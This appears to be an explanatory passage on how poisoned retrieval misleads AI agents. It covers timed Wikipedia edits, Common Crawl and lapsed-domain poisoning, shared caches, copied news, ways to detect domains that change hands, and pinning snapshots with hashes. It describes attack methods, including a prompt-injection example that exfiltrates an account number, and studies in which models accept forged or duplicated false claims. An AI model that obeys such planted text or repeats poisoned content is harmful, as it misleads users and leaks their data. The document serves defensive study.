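| What the agent reads | When a short-lived false edit reaches it | How long the agent keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| The live article | If it opens the page before the reversion | For that answer, unless it stores the page |
| A search service's copy | If the crawler visits before the reversion | Until the service refreshes its copy |
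| A stream of changes | Almost always | Until it processes the reversion |
| A dump or other full copy | If the false text is there at the cut-off | Until its operator loads a later copy |

The tools that let ChatGPT or Claude open a web page belong in the first two rows, since a fetch may return the live page or a cached one. Google's panel on Altman can't have come from a monthly dump, because it showed the false date within hours of the edit. Dumps and other full copies are more common in systems that companies or universities run for themselves, especially if the systems must work offline or answer many questions cheaply. Researchers also like them because everyone testing a system can search the same text.

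People who use such a copy may not know how it was made. Wikimedia Enterprise has published a set of English and French articles on Kaggle, a site for sharing machine learning data, and last updated it in May 2026. A developer who loads that set into an assistant gets text that has been out of Wikipedia's control for months, though every article carries Wikipedia's name. An allowlist might not check a local file, but if it did, it would probably accept this one as Wikipedia.

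If a false edit is made at a random moment, the average time it spends in an assistant's copy of the article doesn't depend on how often the copy is replaced. Suppose the edit lasts 2.5 hours. A copy replaced every 30 days has about a 1 in 290 chance of including the edit, but then keeps it for 30 days. If the copy is replaced daily, the chance rises to about 1 in 10, but the edit stays for only one day. The average is 2.5 hours in both cases, the same as for the live article.

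A successfully timed edit upsets this balance because it gets into the copy however often copies are made. The assistant with the monthly copy then repeats the false text for 30 times as long as the one with the daily copy.

### Common Crawl, where timing matters less

Common Crawl is a non-profit that collects pages from across the web and publishes them roughly once a month. Many collections of training text start from its files. The crawl that ended on 8 October 2022 held 3.15 billion pages from 34 million registered domains, and 1.3 billion of the page addresses hadn't appeared in any earlier crawl.

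In an appendix, Carlini and colleagues describe an attack on Common Crawl that combines features of split-view and frontrunning poisoning. An attacker registers a lapsed domain that appeared in an earlier crawl, and the crawler collects the new content on its next visit. As with a Wikipedia dump, that content goes into a published file that later corrections don't change. But no volunteers review the pages, so the attacker can keep the domain until the crawler comes, without having to predict when. The attacker can also add pages and links for the crawler to follow, which puts false text at addresses Common Crawl didn't already know.

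The researchers didn't carry out this attack, but the crawler's visits to their own domains suggest that the wait could be long. One domain received more than 90% of the recorded visits, while others, some owned since December 2020, received few. Common Crawl seems to give lower priority to addresses that fail repeatedly. The researchers had set their domains to return errors, so a domain with working pages might have received more visits.

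Common Crawl is so large that one attacker can hardly affect it as a whole, but developers usually filter it into smaller collections, where planted text that passes the filter makes up a much larger share. The researchers calculate that one megabyte of planted text, roughly the length of two long novels, would be 2.5 billionths of a full crawl. In CC-100, which sorts text from Common Crawl by language, the same megabyte would be about 0.001% of the English part and 9.1% of the part in Oromo, a language that tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Ethiopia.

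These figures concern a model's training data. Seiden and colleagues traced some chatbots' sources to search crawlers. Those chatbots got their text from Google, Bing or Brave, so a bad page in Common Crawl wouldn't reach them through search. It could still affect the answers a model gives without searching.

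## Why does one corrupted source mislead many agents at once?

Developers often run several AI agents on the same question and take the majority answer, or have one agent check another's work. This helps when the agents make separate mistakes. But if they all read the same false page, they will probably make the same mistake and agree with one another. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they depend on the same faulty part.

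In October 1996, an Aeroperú Boeing 757 took off from Lima with tape covering the small openings through which it measured outside air pressure. Aircraft calculate altitude from that pressure, so all the altimeters in the cockpit were wrong. When the pilots asked air traffic control how high they were, the controller read out the altitude that the plane itself was transmitting, which seemed to confirm the instruments. The plane crashed into the Pacific and all 70 people on board died.

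### What agents have in common

An organisation that runs many agents is likely to give them all the same allowlist. A re-registered domain on the list then passes every agent's check.

Agents from different companies can also share a search cache. Many chatbots get their text from the same few search crawlers, so someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may be relying on the same stored page twice. Systems that load the same Wikipedia dump share any false sentence in it until their operators load a later dump.

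Even agents that search separately tend to find the same pages. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) ran single agents repeatedly on 830 difficult research questions, using the same documents and search tool each time. One agent made 40 attempts at each question. It solved 21.2% of the questions every time and 13.5% never. The study also measured how much the retrieved documents overlapped between runs, and estimated from this that 20 runs were worth only about 4.6 independent ones. The estimate uses a standard formula:

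**effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here n is the number of runs or voters, and r measures how much they have in common, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). An average overlap of about 18% reduces 20 runs to the equivalent of 4.6 independent ones. As n grows, the result levels off at 1/r, and if r is 1, the result is 1 for any n. *Odds Law* (2026) applies the formula to voters whose errors are correlated, and finds that at a correlation of 0.1 a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

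### A 42-minute edit and 1,000 agents

Suppose a false edit stays on Wikipedia for 42 minutes, as the first one to Sam Altman's biography did. A cache copies the page once every 24 hours, or 1,440 minutes, at a time unrelated to the edit. The chance that it copies the false version is 42/1,440, about 2.9%. If it does, it serves that version for the next 24 hours. On average, the cache therefore serves the false version for 42 minutes (2.9% of 1,440), the same as with live reading or copies of a dump.

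Now suppose that 1,000 agents need this page:

| How the agents read the page | Effect of the false edit | Can a majority vote correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Live | All 1,000 are wrong for 42 minutes | Not during those 42 minutes |
| 1,000 separate caches | About 29 are wrong for 24 hours | Yes |
| One shared cache | A 2.9% chance that all 1,000 are wrong for 24 hours | No |

The average amount of false service is the same in each row, 42,000 minutes across all the agents. With separate caches, usually between 19 and 40 agents would be wrong, too few to win a vote. With a shared cache, the vote is nearly always right, but when it is wrong, all 1,000 agents are wrong together. A reader would probably find that unanimous vote more convincing than a correct vote of 971 to 29. With separate caches, the 29 dissenting votes would also have been a sign that something was wrong with the page.

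The number of caches matters more than the number of agents. If the 1,000 agents were split evenly among three caches, most agents would be wrong only if at least two caches copied the false version, which has a chance of about 1 in 400. The caches must also refresh at unrelated times for this to hold, because caches that all refresh at midnight would copy the same version.

Sharing a cache isn't always worse. If each agent answers a different person, the average person's risk is the same in all three cases. A shared cache also misses most short-lived edits, which is one reason to use cached search as a defence, and its operator can correct the page for everybody at once. Sharing does harm when somebody treats agreement among the agents as evidence, or when the agents act on what they read. If the agents traded stocks and the page falsely reported a chief executive's death, 29 agents selling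 might go unnoticed, but 1,000 selling together could move the price.

### When the cache follows the page

The 2.9% depends on the cache refreshing at a random moment. A service that copies a page whenever it changes captures nearly every edit, apart from those that volunteers revert before the service reacts. The harm then depends on how quickly it picks up the reversion:

**time of false service = survival time − delay in copying the edit + delay in copying the reversion**

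If the service takes five minutes to copy the edit and five minutes to copy the reversion, its cache serves the false text for 42 minutes. If it copies the edit after five minutes but takes two hours to copy the reversion, the false text stays for 157 minutes. This may have happened with Google's panel on Altman, which probably still showed the false text after the correction.

The worst case is a service that picks up an edit immediately but misses the reversion until its next daily refresh. All 1,000 agents could then be wrong for most of a day, and this would happen after almost every false edit instead of about 1 in 34. Search companies don't publish these delays, so outsiders can't tell which case is closest to what happens.

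### When trusted sites copy each other

An agent that checks a claim on a second allowlisted site gains little protection if that site took the claim from the first.

In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. As a joke, he wrote that the animal was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. Eric Randall told the story in his 2014 New Yorker article, *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark*. The invented name stayed in the Wikipedia article for about six years, and several newspapers and a university press book used it during that time. A Wikipedia editor then cited one of the newspaper articles as the source for the name.

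This is called circular citation, or citogenesis. By the end, an agent with an allowlist of encyclopedias, national newspapers and academic publishers could have found the name in all three. Deleting the original sentence from Wikipedia wouldn't have removed the name from the other two.

Copying between news sites is common. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 were near-copies of an article from another outlet. This is a lower bound, because the sample left out most of the collection it came from and the copy-detection software missed every article that a language model had reworded. Of 150 matching pairs that the researchers classified with an AI assistant, 52 came from the same news agency and 40 from outlets with the same owner. An allowlist of twenty newspapers may therefore provide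 far fewer than twenty independent accounts of a story.

The researchers then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They made up 80 false claims about invented people and showed each model either one report of a claim or three identical reports from different invented outlets. In a third condition, a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted:

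| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The increase from one report to three was statistically significant only for Llama and phi4, which are small models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the copies when their common source was apparent, but accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording and gave no sign that they were related. Since the people were invented, the models had no other information about them, and they accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rates.

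Medical allowlists have a similar problem. The sites in OpenAI's semaglutide example include PubMed, ClinicalTrials.gov and the FDA, all of which can carry results from the same trial. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found that language models gave too much weight to several publications from one clinical trial. Each publication may add information, but a flaw in the trial's patient selection would affect them all.

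### Why the reports alone can't settle it

Bara (2026) proves in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* that nobody can always detect copying from the text of the reports. Suppose two sources each have a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, with no reason beforehand to favour either answer, and both say yes. If they investigated separately, the chance that the answer is yes rises to about 84.5%. If one copied the other, it stays at 70%. The reports look the same in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the wrong probability in at least one case.

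Bara also ran an experiment in which a small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated their revenue. When a program combined 32 estimates from the same memo as though they were independent, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true figure only 26.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for a single estimate. With 16 estimates from 16 independent memos, the intervals contained the true figure 92.7% of the time. Reading one memo many times averaged out some of the model's arithmetic mistakes, but it could not correct an error in the memo.

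The obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, but this can make its answers less accurate. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models six reports from two sources, three from each, and compared their answers with the exact probability. When reports from the same source were exact copies, counting each source once was correct. When the reports had independent errors despite their shared label, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly and ended up further from the right answer than without it. The rule is sound for a false sentence in a shared cache, because every agent receives the same words.

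### Experiments on agents that share false material

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested something close to the 1,000-agent example on a small scale in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. Three copies of a model debated a question after one, two or all three of them had read the same false passage. No agent was trying to deceive the others. The researchers used three open models and questions on common sense, ethics and general knowledge.

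When one agent had read the passage, the other two often outvoted it, as agents with separate caches would. But on the ethics questions, agents that debated were 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate than agents that voted without talking. When all three had read the passage, debate was 14 to 47 points less accurate than when none had. Debate usually still did better than a simple vote in that case, since the models could bring up what they knew from training, but the debating group did worse than a single agent that hadn't read the passage.

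A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points when the agents voted, and it caused no measurable loss when the information was true. An instruction to believe every allowlisted site is the opposite of this warning. The debates used only passages that two AI judges had confirmed as misleading, so an ordinary false passage would probably do less damage.

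Some systems divide the work instead, so that one agent reads the sources and another writes the answer. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested a chain in which a hostile model tried to mislead a worker, which then reported to a third model that had not seen the source. The third model repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases in which the worker had accepted it. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, served as the third model. When given the source itself, they made no errors in 780 trials.

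Reopening a page to check another agent's report works when the source is genuine. If a shared cache contains a false edit, the agent that reopens the page will find the same edit.

Wang and Mannby also planted forged files among genuine ones and let the agents search them. Most of the forgeries had a date that made no sense and lacked a catalogue line. When the researchers fixed both flaws in a forged correction notice, Claude Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in all 180, even though the genuine record was still among the files. A careful model can therefore catch a forgery only if something about it looks wrong, and a false sentence on the real Wikipedia has the right address and format.

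*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) also found that access to the original material did not reliably protect agents. The agents read a shared feed of true items that suggested a false conclusion. They accepted that conclusion more than half the time, whether they took a majority vote or asked a judge that could see the feed.

In these two studies, the agents mostly lacked the correct information or had no reason to doubt the false version. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) looked at groups in which one agent gave false testimony and another had the truth. Of the agents that had heard only the true account in the first round, 83% had also heard the false one by the second, while only 38% of those that had heard only the false account had also heard the true one. Among agents that had heard both, fewer than 45% voted for the truth.

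### Would a mixture of models help?

Different models' errors overlap even without shared retrieval, though using several could still help because they may notice different problems with a page. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

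Shared evidence can add to this. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama to judge the outcomes of real events from retrieved evidence. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, which the study attributes mainly to ambiguous, incomplete or misleading evidence. By the formula above, an average correlation of 0.6 makes the three models worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) tested false documents in the reference libraries of AI security agents. Some documents misled only certain models, but others misled Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini.

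Adding separate sources is therefore a stronger remedy than adding models. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a test that groups an answer's citations by where the evidence originated, such as an interview, an experiment or a dataset. Reposts and rewritten press releases count as one origin, and the answer passes only if it has at least two. A developer could apply the same test to a group of agents by logging the page, version and retrieval time behind each vote. If the agents shared a cache, the log would show 1,000 votes based on the same copy of one page.

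## Can a retrieval system notice that a domain has changed hands?

Checking the domains on a shared allowlist once could protect every agent that uses the list. The check compares each domain with its state when somebody vetted it, so the developer would have to save a few facts at that time, such as the registration date, the name servers and a copy of the site. Any of these can reveal a new owner, but each also misses some changes or raises false alarms.

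### What the registration record shows

The best single clue is the date the current registration began. Registries publish it through WHOIS, which returns text for people to read, and RDAP, a newer lookup service designed for software. If the date is later than the vetting, the old registration ended and somebody registered the name again. That could be the old owner recovering the name, but someone should look at the site again either way.

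*Zombies in Alternate Realities* (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and Sommese, 2026) used RDAP dates to measure how often other systems go on trusting a domain after its registration has ended. However, Estonia's .ee had no RDAP server, and records for Germany's .de omitted the registration date. *WHOIS Right?* (Fernandez, Hureau and colleagues, 2024) found RDAP servers for only 9% of country-code top-level domains. It also compared WHOIS and RDAP records for 55 million domains and found that the two sources disagreed on an important field, such as the creation date or the name servers, for 7.6% of them. A monitor that switched between the two sources could therefore report a change that never happened.

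Neither service usually shows who holds a domain, because registries and registrars hide personal details to comply with European privacy law. If a domain is sold without its registration lapsing, the sale may therefore not appear in either.

A transfer date is not a reliable sign that a domain has changed hands. A draft from ICANN (2026) distinguishes an "internal transfer", which gives a domain to a new holder, from the domain transfer operation, which moves it to a new registrar. A charity that switches registrars may get a new transfer date while keeping its domain, and a sale between two customers of one registrar may produce no transfer date.

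### Outages, name servers and certificates

A lapsed domain usually goes offline for weeks before its owner changes, and this gap can serve as a warning. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues looked for such gaps in the daily lists of active names that many registries share with researchers, and treated a gap of 80 days or more as strong evidence that the old registration had ended. This threshold excludes ordinary outages, but a deleted .com name can be back online with a new holder after about 35 days. For names that drop-catching services took at once, the researchers relied entirely on the registration date. They preferred to miss some changes rather than flag domains that hadn't changed hands, and they had not yet tested their method against a registry's full history.

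An outage also doesn't mean the domain will change owners. *Domain-Z* (Lever, Walls and colleagues) describes how the makers of the photo editor GIMP forgot to renew their domain and recovered it after users reported that the site was down.

A change of name servers, the machines that tell a visitor's software where to find a site, is a weaker clue. Name servers often change when a domain gets a new owner, but also when the existing owner switches hosting companies. They may stay the same if the buyer and seller both use the same large provider.

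Certificates are even weaker evidence that a domain has changed hands. A certificate lets a browser confirm that its encrypted connection leads to someone who has proved control of the domain. Public logs record new certificates, so a developer could look for a long gap between certificates or an unfamiliar issuer. But many certificates last only 90 days, so a new one is routine, and a new owner can get one as easily as the old owner did.

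A valid certificate also doesn't prove that a domain has the same owner, because certificates can outlive domain registrations. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains. Among 675,000 that had outlived their domain's registration and then expired or been cancelled, the median certificate stayed valid for 75 days after the registration ended, and the issuers had cancelled only 4.3% early. Servers were still presenting about 7,300 of the old certificates after somebody re-registered the domains. Newly registered domains are often short-lived, so these rates probably overstate the problem for the established sites on an allowlist.

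### Comparing a site with its old copies

A change of subject matter is often the easiest to see. Futurism's *Going Wireless* describes a subdomain of the magazine *Wired* that went from fashion advice to an Indonesian online casino between two copies in the Internet Archive. *Wired* still owned its domain, so checking the registration date would not have caught the change, but a language model that read both copies should have noticed it.

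The comparison fails when the new owner imitates the old site. Retraction Watch's *Three journals' web domains expired. Then major indexes pointed to hijacked versions* (2023) reports that the domain of the *Journal of Academic Leadership* lapsed and that a fake version of the journal later appeared there. Scopus, a large index of research journals, listed the link and later removed it. Clarivate's Master Journal List also linked to an imitation of another journal, *Lampyrid*. Researchers use these indexes much as an agent uses an allowlist. A new registration date would have been a better clue than the text.

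### A search for bought domains

Carlini and colleagues combined two of these signals to check whether anyone had already bought domains to poison an image dataset. They looked for domains whose pictures had changed and whose WHOIS record showed a purchase since the dataset's release.

The researchers still had the original pictures for CC-3M. They considered only domains with more than ten pictures in the dataset, and first used a perceptual comparison, which checks whether two pictures look alike. This comparison and the purchase date together flagged one domain. A squatter, someone who holds domain names in the hope of profiting from them, had bought it, and its server returned an advertisement for every picture requested. The signals had correctly detected a change of owner, but not a poisoning attempt.

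The researchers then compared exact hashes, which differ if a file changes at all. This flagged two more domains, both false alarms. Their registrations had lapsed, but the same owners still held them and had only re-encoded the pictures. Together, the two methods found one real change and raised two false alarms. Three results are too few to give an error rate, and without a list of the domains that had really changed hands, nobody can say how many the search missed.

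LAION-400M was harder to test because the researchers had only the CLIP model's numerical summaries of the original pictures. Five months after the first version, about 4.1 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains (73%) served at least one picture whose summary had changed noticeably. Four months later the figure was 4.2 million. It should have risen more if owners had been replacing pictures at a steady rate, so much of the change may come from how the pictures were saved or compared. The researchers examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed pictures. Many still had their original owners or were for sale, and none looked malicious.

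An alarm triggered only by changed content would therefore have gone off for nearly three domains in four. Carlini and colleagues also point out that an attacker could craft a picture that passes a perceptual comparison. Text is similarly hard to check, because an exact comparison flags a page when its copyright year changes, while a comparison of general meaning could miss a single altered digit in a drug dose.

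### Detecting a new owner from DNS lookups

Lever and colleagues built their detector, Alembic, because registration records were too expensive to collect in bulk. It uses stored observations of ordinary DNS lookups, in which software asks for a site's network address. For each candidate date, it takes seven days with recorded lookups before the date and seven after it, all within 120 days, and adds three numbers:

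**score = change in addresses + change in lookup volume + change in the administrative record**

The score is the sum of three numbers, each from 0 to 1, so it runs from 0 to 3. The first is the share of the site's network addresses that were not used in both periods. If a site used addresses A and B before the date and B and C after it, only one of the three appears in both periods, so the number is about 0.67. The second comes from a statistical test of whether the daily number of lookups differs between the periods. The third applies the first calculation to the domain's main name server and its administrator's email address, each counting for half.

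Suppose a medical society moves its site, name server and email to a new company but keeps the same readers. It might score 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4, while a stranger who took over the domain might score 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9. In these invented cases, the scores differ only because of traffic, and a lapsed domain can keep much of its old traffic.

To test Alembic, the researchers used archived WHOIS records showing 17,838 changes of owner among 11,564 domains. Only 4,543 of the changes (25.5%) fell within a period with enough lookups for Alembic to calculate a score. This percentage measures coverage rather than accuracy. It doesn't show how many of the 4,543 changes received a high score, and the test did not produce a false-alarm rate. Popular sites have lookups every day, so coverage would probably be better on a typical allowlist. The researchers presented the algorithm as a first step.

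A search company might have the lookup data that Alembic needs, but a small developer probably doesn't. Lever and colleagues suggest that WHOIS may be enough for a short list. Registries commonly limited each user to fewer than 1,000 queries a day, but that would still cover most allowlists.

Waiting for the new owner to misbehave is much slower. Expired domains that ended up on public blacklists got there an average of 692 days after expiring.

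### Can one trusted site vouch for another?

*Indicator of Benignity*, a 2026 security conference paper by Liu, Sun and colleagues, describes another attempt to establish who is behind a domain. Their system, IOBHunter, looks for evidence that a domain flagged as malicious is harmless, either because a trusted organisation owns it or because a trusted source vouches for it. A language model searches for pages that vouch for the domain, then for pages that vouch for those, until the chain reaches a government organisation or the search finds nothing more.

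The researchers tested the system on domains that a security company had wrongly flagged. With GPT-4o, it was correct 99.22% of the time when it judged a domain harmless, and it found 68.6% of the harmless domains. In a two-month deployment, it examined about 15 million flagged domains and found trusted evidence for 6,571. Staff confirmed that 4,338 of these were harmless. In 182 cases the evidence was wrong, mostly because the model had invented something. In the remaining 2,051 the evidence was true, but staff confirmed malicious activity and classed the sites as compromised.

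The system doesn't check for changes of ownership, so it is only a partial answer to the question. A health ministry's page may recommend a charity's website for years after the charity has lost the domain, and a chain of trust built on that link would lead to the new owner. The method could be useful once some other sign suggests that a domain has changed hands, if it accepted only pages written since the suspected change. A recent page from a trusted body that still directs people to the domain would be good evidence that the owner is the same.

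### Checks already in use

The Python Package Index (PyPI), where programmers download software written in Python, has a similar problem with email addresses. If the domain in a publisher's address expires, a stranger can register it, request a password reset and possibly take over the account. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that this happened to at least one project in 2022.

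PyPI now uses an outside service to check the status of these domains every 30 days. When a domain enters the redemption period, PyPI marks its email addresses as unverified and stops sending password resets to them. It marked more than 1,800 addresses as unverified between early June and 18 August 2025. About 1,500 seem to have been an initial batch, which would leave roughly 300 for the following weeks. PyPI didn't report how many of the domains a stranger later registered, so these figures don't show how many attacks it prevented.

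The 30-day interval suits .com well, because the redemption period also lasts 30 days. An allowlist could suspend an entry under the same rule. A false alarm would do little harm, since the site is normally offline by then.

Other systems check a domain once and never again, as most allowlists do. Maven Central, a repository of Java software, lets publishers use a name based on a domain after they prove they control it. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that 4,842 of 31,853 such names (15.2%) were based on domains whose registrations had since ended, and 214 of the publishers had released software after somebody re-registered the domain. Most registrations ended just after an anniversary, when the owner failed to renew, so the researchers recommend checking once a year, after that date.

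Wikipedia deals with changes of ownership after they happen. Its page *Link rot/Usurpations* calls a cited domain "usurped" if somebody has taken it over, typically after it expired. If an archived copy of the source exists, editors link to it and mark the original address as usurped. If there is no copy but readers can find the source offline, as with a newspaper, editors delete the address and keep the citation. Otherwise they remove the whole citation. A program called WaybackMedic can apply these rules automatically, but people still have to notice the change and report the domain.

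### How many alarms would a list of 500 domains produce?

Suppose five domains on a list of 500 change hands in a year. Three lapse and strangers register them, a registrar auctions the fourth without deleting the registration, and the owner of the fifth sells it privately. The numbers below are invented, except for the 73% from LAION-400M used to calculate false alarms for changed content.

| What triggers the alarm | Real changes found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
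|---|---|---|---|
| A new creation date | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| New name servers | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| New subject matter | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| Any changed content | 5 | 361 | 1% |
| A new creation date or new subject matter | 5 | 11 | 31% |

A new creation date gives a false alarm when an owner loses a domain and registers it again. A change of name servers gives a false alarm for about a tenth of the 495 domains that did not change hands, and a language model wrongly reports that the site's subject has changed for 2% of them. The model also misses a domain whose new owner copied the old site, but that domain has a new creation date, so using the model and the creation date together finds all five domains that changed hands.

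If each alarm takes a person 15 minutes to investigate, the combined check takes four hours of work a year, while an alarm for every content change would take more than 90. The person would probably stop investigating long before then. The four-hour estimate assumes that the model misjudges only 2% of the sites over the whole year. If it misjudged a different 2% at every monthly check, it would raise about 119 false alarms instead of ten.

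The result depends heavily on how often domains change hands. A list of national agencies might lose one domain every two years. The combined check would still raise about 11 false alarms a year, so only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Checking only the creation date and redemption status might be better for such a list, even though it would miss a sale.

### Changes that leave the registration intact

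Checks of registration dates or expiry can't catch a private sale in which the domain never lapses. PyPI deliberately ignores these sales because it assumes both parties agreed to a legitimate transfer, but a buyer can still be dishonest. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues describe an attacker who bought a company whose WordPress plugins had more than 20,000 active installations, then released new versions containing a backdoor. A buyer could misuse a respected website in the same way.

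Hacked sites also pass such checks. The 2,051 compromised names that Liu and colleagues found had genuine evidence of trust. Comparing pages with older copies may reveal an altered page, but a page the hackers added has no older copy.

Abandoned subdomains, like those of the CDC, are a third blind spot. Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues confirmed in *Dangling Resources Abuse on Cloud Platforms* (2024) that attackers were taking over cloud resources that legitimate organisations had released. Finding these subdomains requires checking where each one points and whether the organisation still controls that address.

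Even an organisation's main website can be at risk when another organisation lets a domain expire. In 2012 some of the name servers for Benedictine University in the United States were on a domain that belonged to another organisation. That domain expired, and a search-marketing company bought it and began sending the university website's visitors to an advertising site. Visitors whose software used one of the other name servers still reached the university, so the fault was intermittent. A monitor would have found it only by checking the registration of every domain that the university's name servers used.

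## Does pinning a snapshot solve the problem?

Registration checks miss private sales, hacked servers and abandoned subdomains. A developer can avoid having to detect such changes by pinning, which means making the agent read only the version of a page that somebody vetted. Pinning keeps every later change away from the agent, including corrections.

### What the developer stores

The smallest thing to store is a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. When a reviewer approves a page, a program downloads it, computes its hash with a function such as SHA-256, and saves the result, which for SHA-256 is always 32 bytes long. The program recomputes the hash each time the agent fetches the page. If even a comma has changed, the hashes differ, and the program discards the page before the model reads it. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256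 hash, so a new owner of the domain can't disguise a change.

Carlini and colleagues recommended this hash check as a defense against split-view poisoning. Hashes for the five billion entries of LAION-5B would take up about 160 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images. But nobody can rebuild a page from its hash, so if the hashes don't match, the agent has no original version to read.

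Wikipedia gives every saved version of an article its own revision number. A developer can record the number of the version that the reviewer read and have the agent request that version instead of the current article. Later edits get new numbers and don't change the recorded version's text. However, Wikipedia displays old versions with the current images and templates (blocks of content that many articles share), so parts of the page can still change. Administrators can also hide an old version. The providers' allowlists match domains and sometimes paths, not revision numbers, so the developer needs a separate program to fetch the right version.

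An archived copy works for any site, and it survives if the original disappears. The developer can save the page or use a copy in the Internet Archive. However, the Archive serves its copies from its own domain, so allowlisting that domain admits old copies of almost any site. Keeping the approved copies on a private server avoids this.

A stored copy also defeats cloaking if the reviewer reads the stored text instead of opening the site in a browser. The reviewer then sees the same words as the agent, including any that the page hides from human visitors.

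### Hashes that nobody checks

PubFig and FaceScrub, two of the older image datasets in the study by Carlini and colleagues, already came with hashes. But for each dataset, only one of the six most popular download programs checked them, and for PubFig, even that one required users to run a second script. Most people who downloaded these datasets therefore had no protection.

One version of LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's URL and caption, but not of the image itself. If a stranger took over the domain and replaced the image, those hashes would still match.

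The researchers have since added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the download program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The protection also depends on who holds the list of hashes. If a site published hashes of its own pages, they would offer no protection after a takeover, because the new owner could replace both the pages and the hashes. A dishonest or hacked maintainer could give different users different lists, so Carlini and colleagues suggest publishing the entries in a public log that anyone can inspect.

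### Cached search

Some AI providers let an agent search stored pages instead of the live web. This is the easiest form of pinning to use, because the provider does all the work, but it is also the least strict.

OpenAI's search tools for developers use the live web unless a developer chooses otherwise. Its coding agent, Codex, does the reverse. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex searches an index of stored results by default and switches to live results if the user gives it full access to the computer. Other products vary:

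| Product | What it reads | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Stored pages by default | Less exposure to prompt injection |
| ChatGPT in Lockdown Mode | Stored pages only | Less risk of private data leaking |
| ChatGPT with offline search, for organisations | Stored pages only | Governance, compliance and data handling |
| Gemini's tool for reading web addresses | A stored page if there is one, otherwise the live page | Speed, cost and access to fresh data |
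| Claude's web fetch tool | A stored or live page | Better performance and fewer repeated requests |

In a prompt injection attack, somebody puts text on a page so that the model will obey it as an instruction. The text might tell an agent to open an address on the attacker's server with the user's account number at the end. On the live web, that request would deliver the number to the attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that cached browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network, so the attacker receives nothing.

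None of these reasons concerns false text or domains with new owners. Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that instructions in a cached page could still make an answer less accurate. OpenAI's offline search is on by default in some regulated workspaces, but its stored pages can also contain inaccurate information or malicious instructions, according to OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*.

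Codex also has a mode between cached and live search. *Indexed Web Search* (Vaughan, 2026) describes it as a live search that can open only the pages OpenAI's server approves. Vaughan rates its prompt injection risk as low, but this is one developer's judgement, not a measurement. If the approved page is then fetched from the live web, approving its address has the same weakness as an allowlist entry.

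### Why a cache is a weak pin

A hash or a revision number lets the developer choose which version the agent reads, whereas with cached search the provider chooses and can replace a stored page at any time. If a stranger takes over a domain, cached search keeps the new text out only until the provider's crawler visits again.

The developer may not know how old the copy is. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, and its offline search results may not include when a page was stored. It therefore advises organisations not to use offline search when they need to prove what a page said on a certain date.

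Gemini's tool has a further gap when a page is new. Google's *URL context* explains that the tool looks for a page in an internal index and fetches it live if it isn't there, as may happen with a very new page. If a stranger registers a medical society's lapsed domain and adds a page about a drug, the index probably won't have that page yet, so the tool would fetch the stranger's text directly. The society's old pages would still have some protection.

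Stored pages can also be wrong because they are old. *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, written by a developer for the Japanese company Classmethod, describes such a case. Claude said Slack's official documentation gave limits of 101 rows and 10,000 characters, but the live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters, as ChatGPT had said. Different Claude models gave the same wrong answer, although the link was correct. The developer concluded that the most likely cause was an old copy in the fetch tool's cache. If so, changing the model didn't help because every model was reading the same copy.

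### When the pinned page was already false

If a developer had pinned Sam Altman's biography at 10:00 UTC on 12 August 2026, while it falsely described his assassination, the pinned version would still describe him as dead. Volunteers corrected the article itself at 10:29.

A hash would fail differently. Because the saved hash matches only the false biography, the agent would accept that version until 10:29 and then reject the corrected one. A hash can detect that a page has changed, but not whether the change was an attack or a repair.

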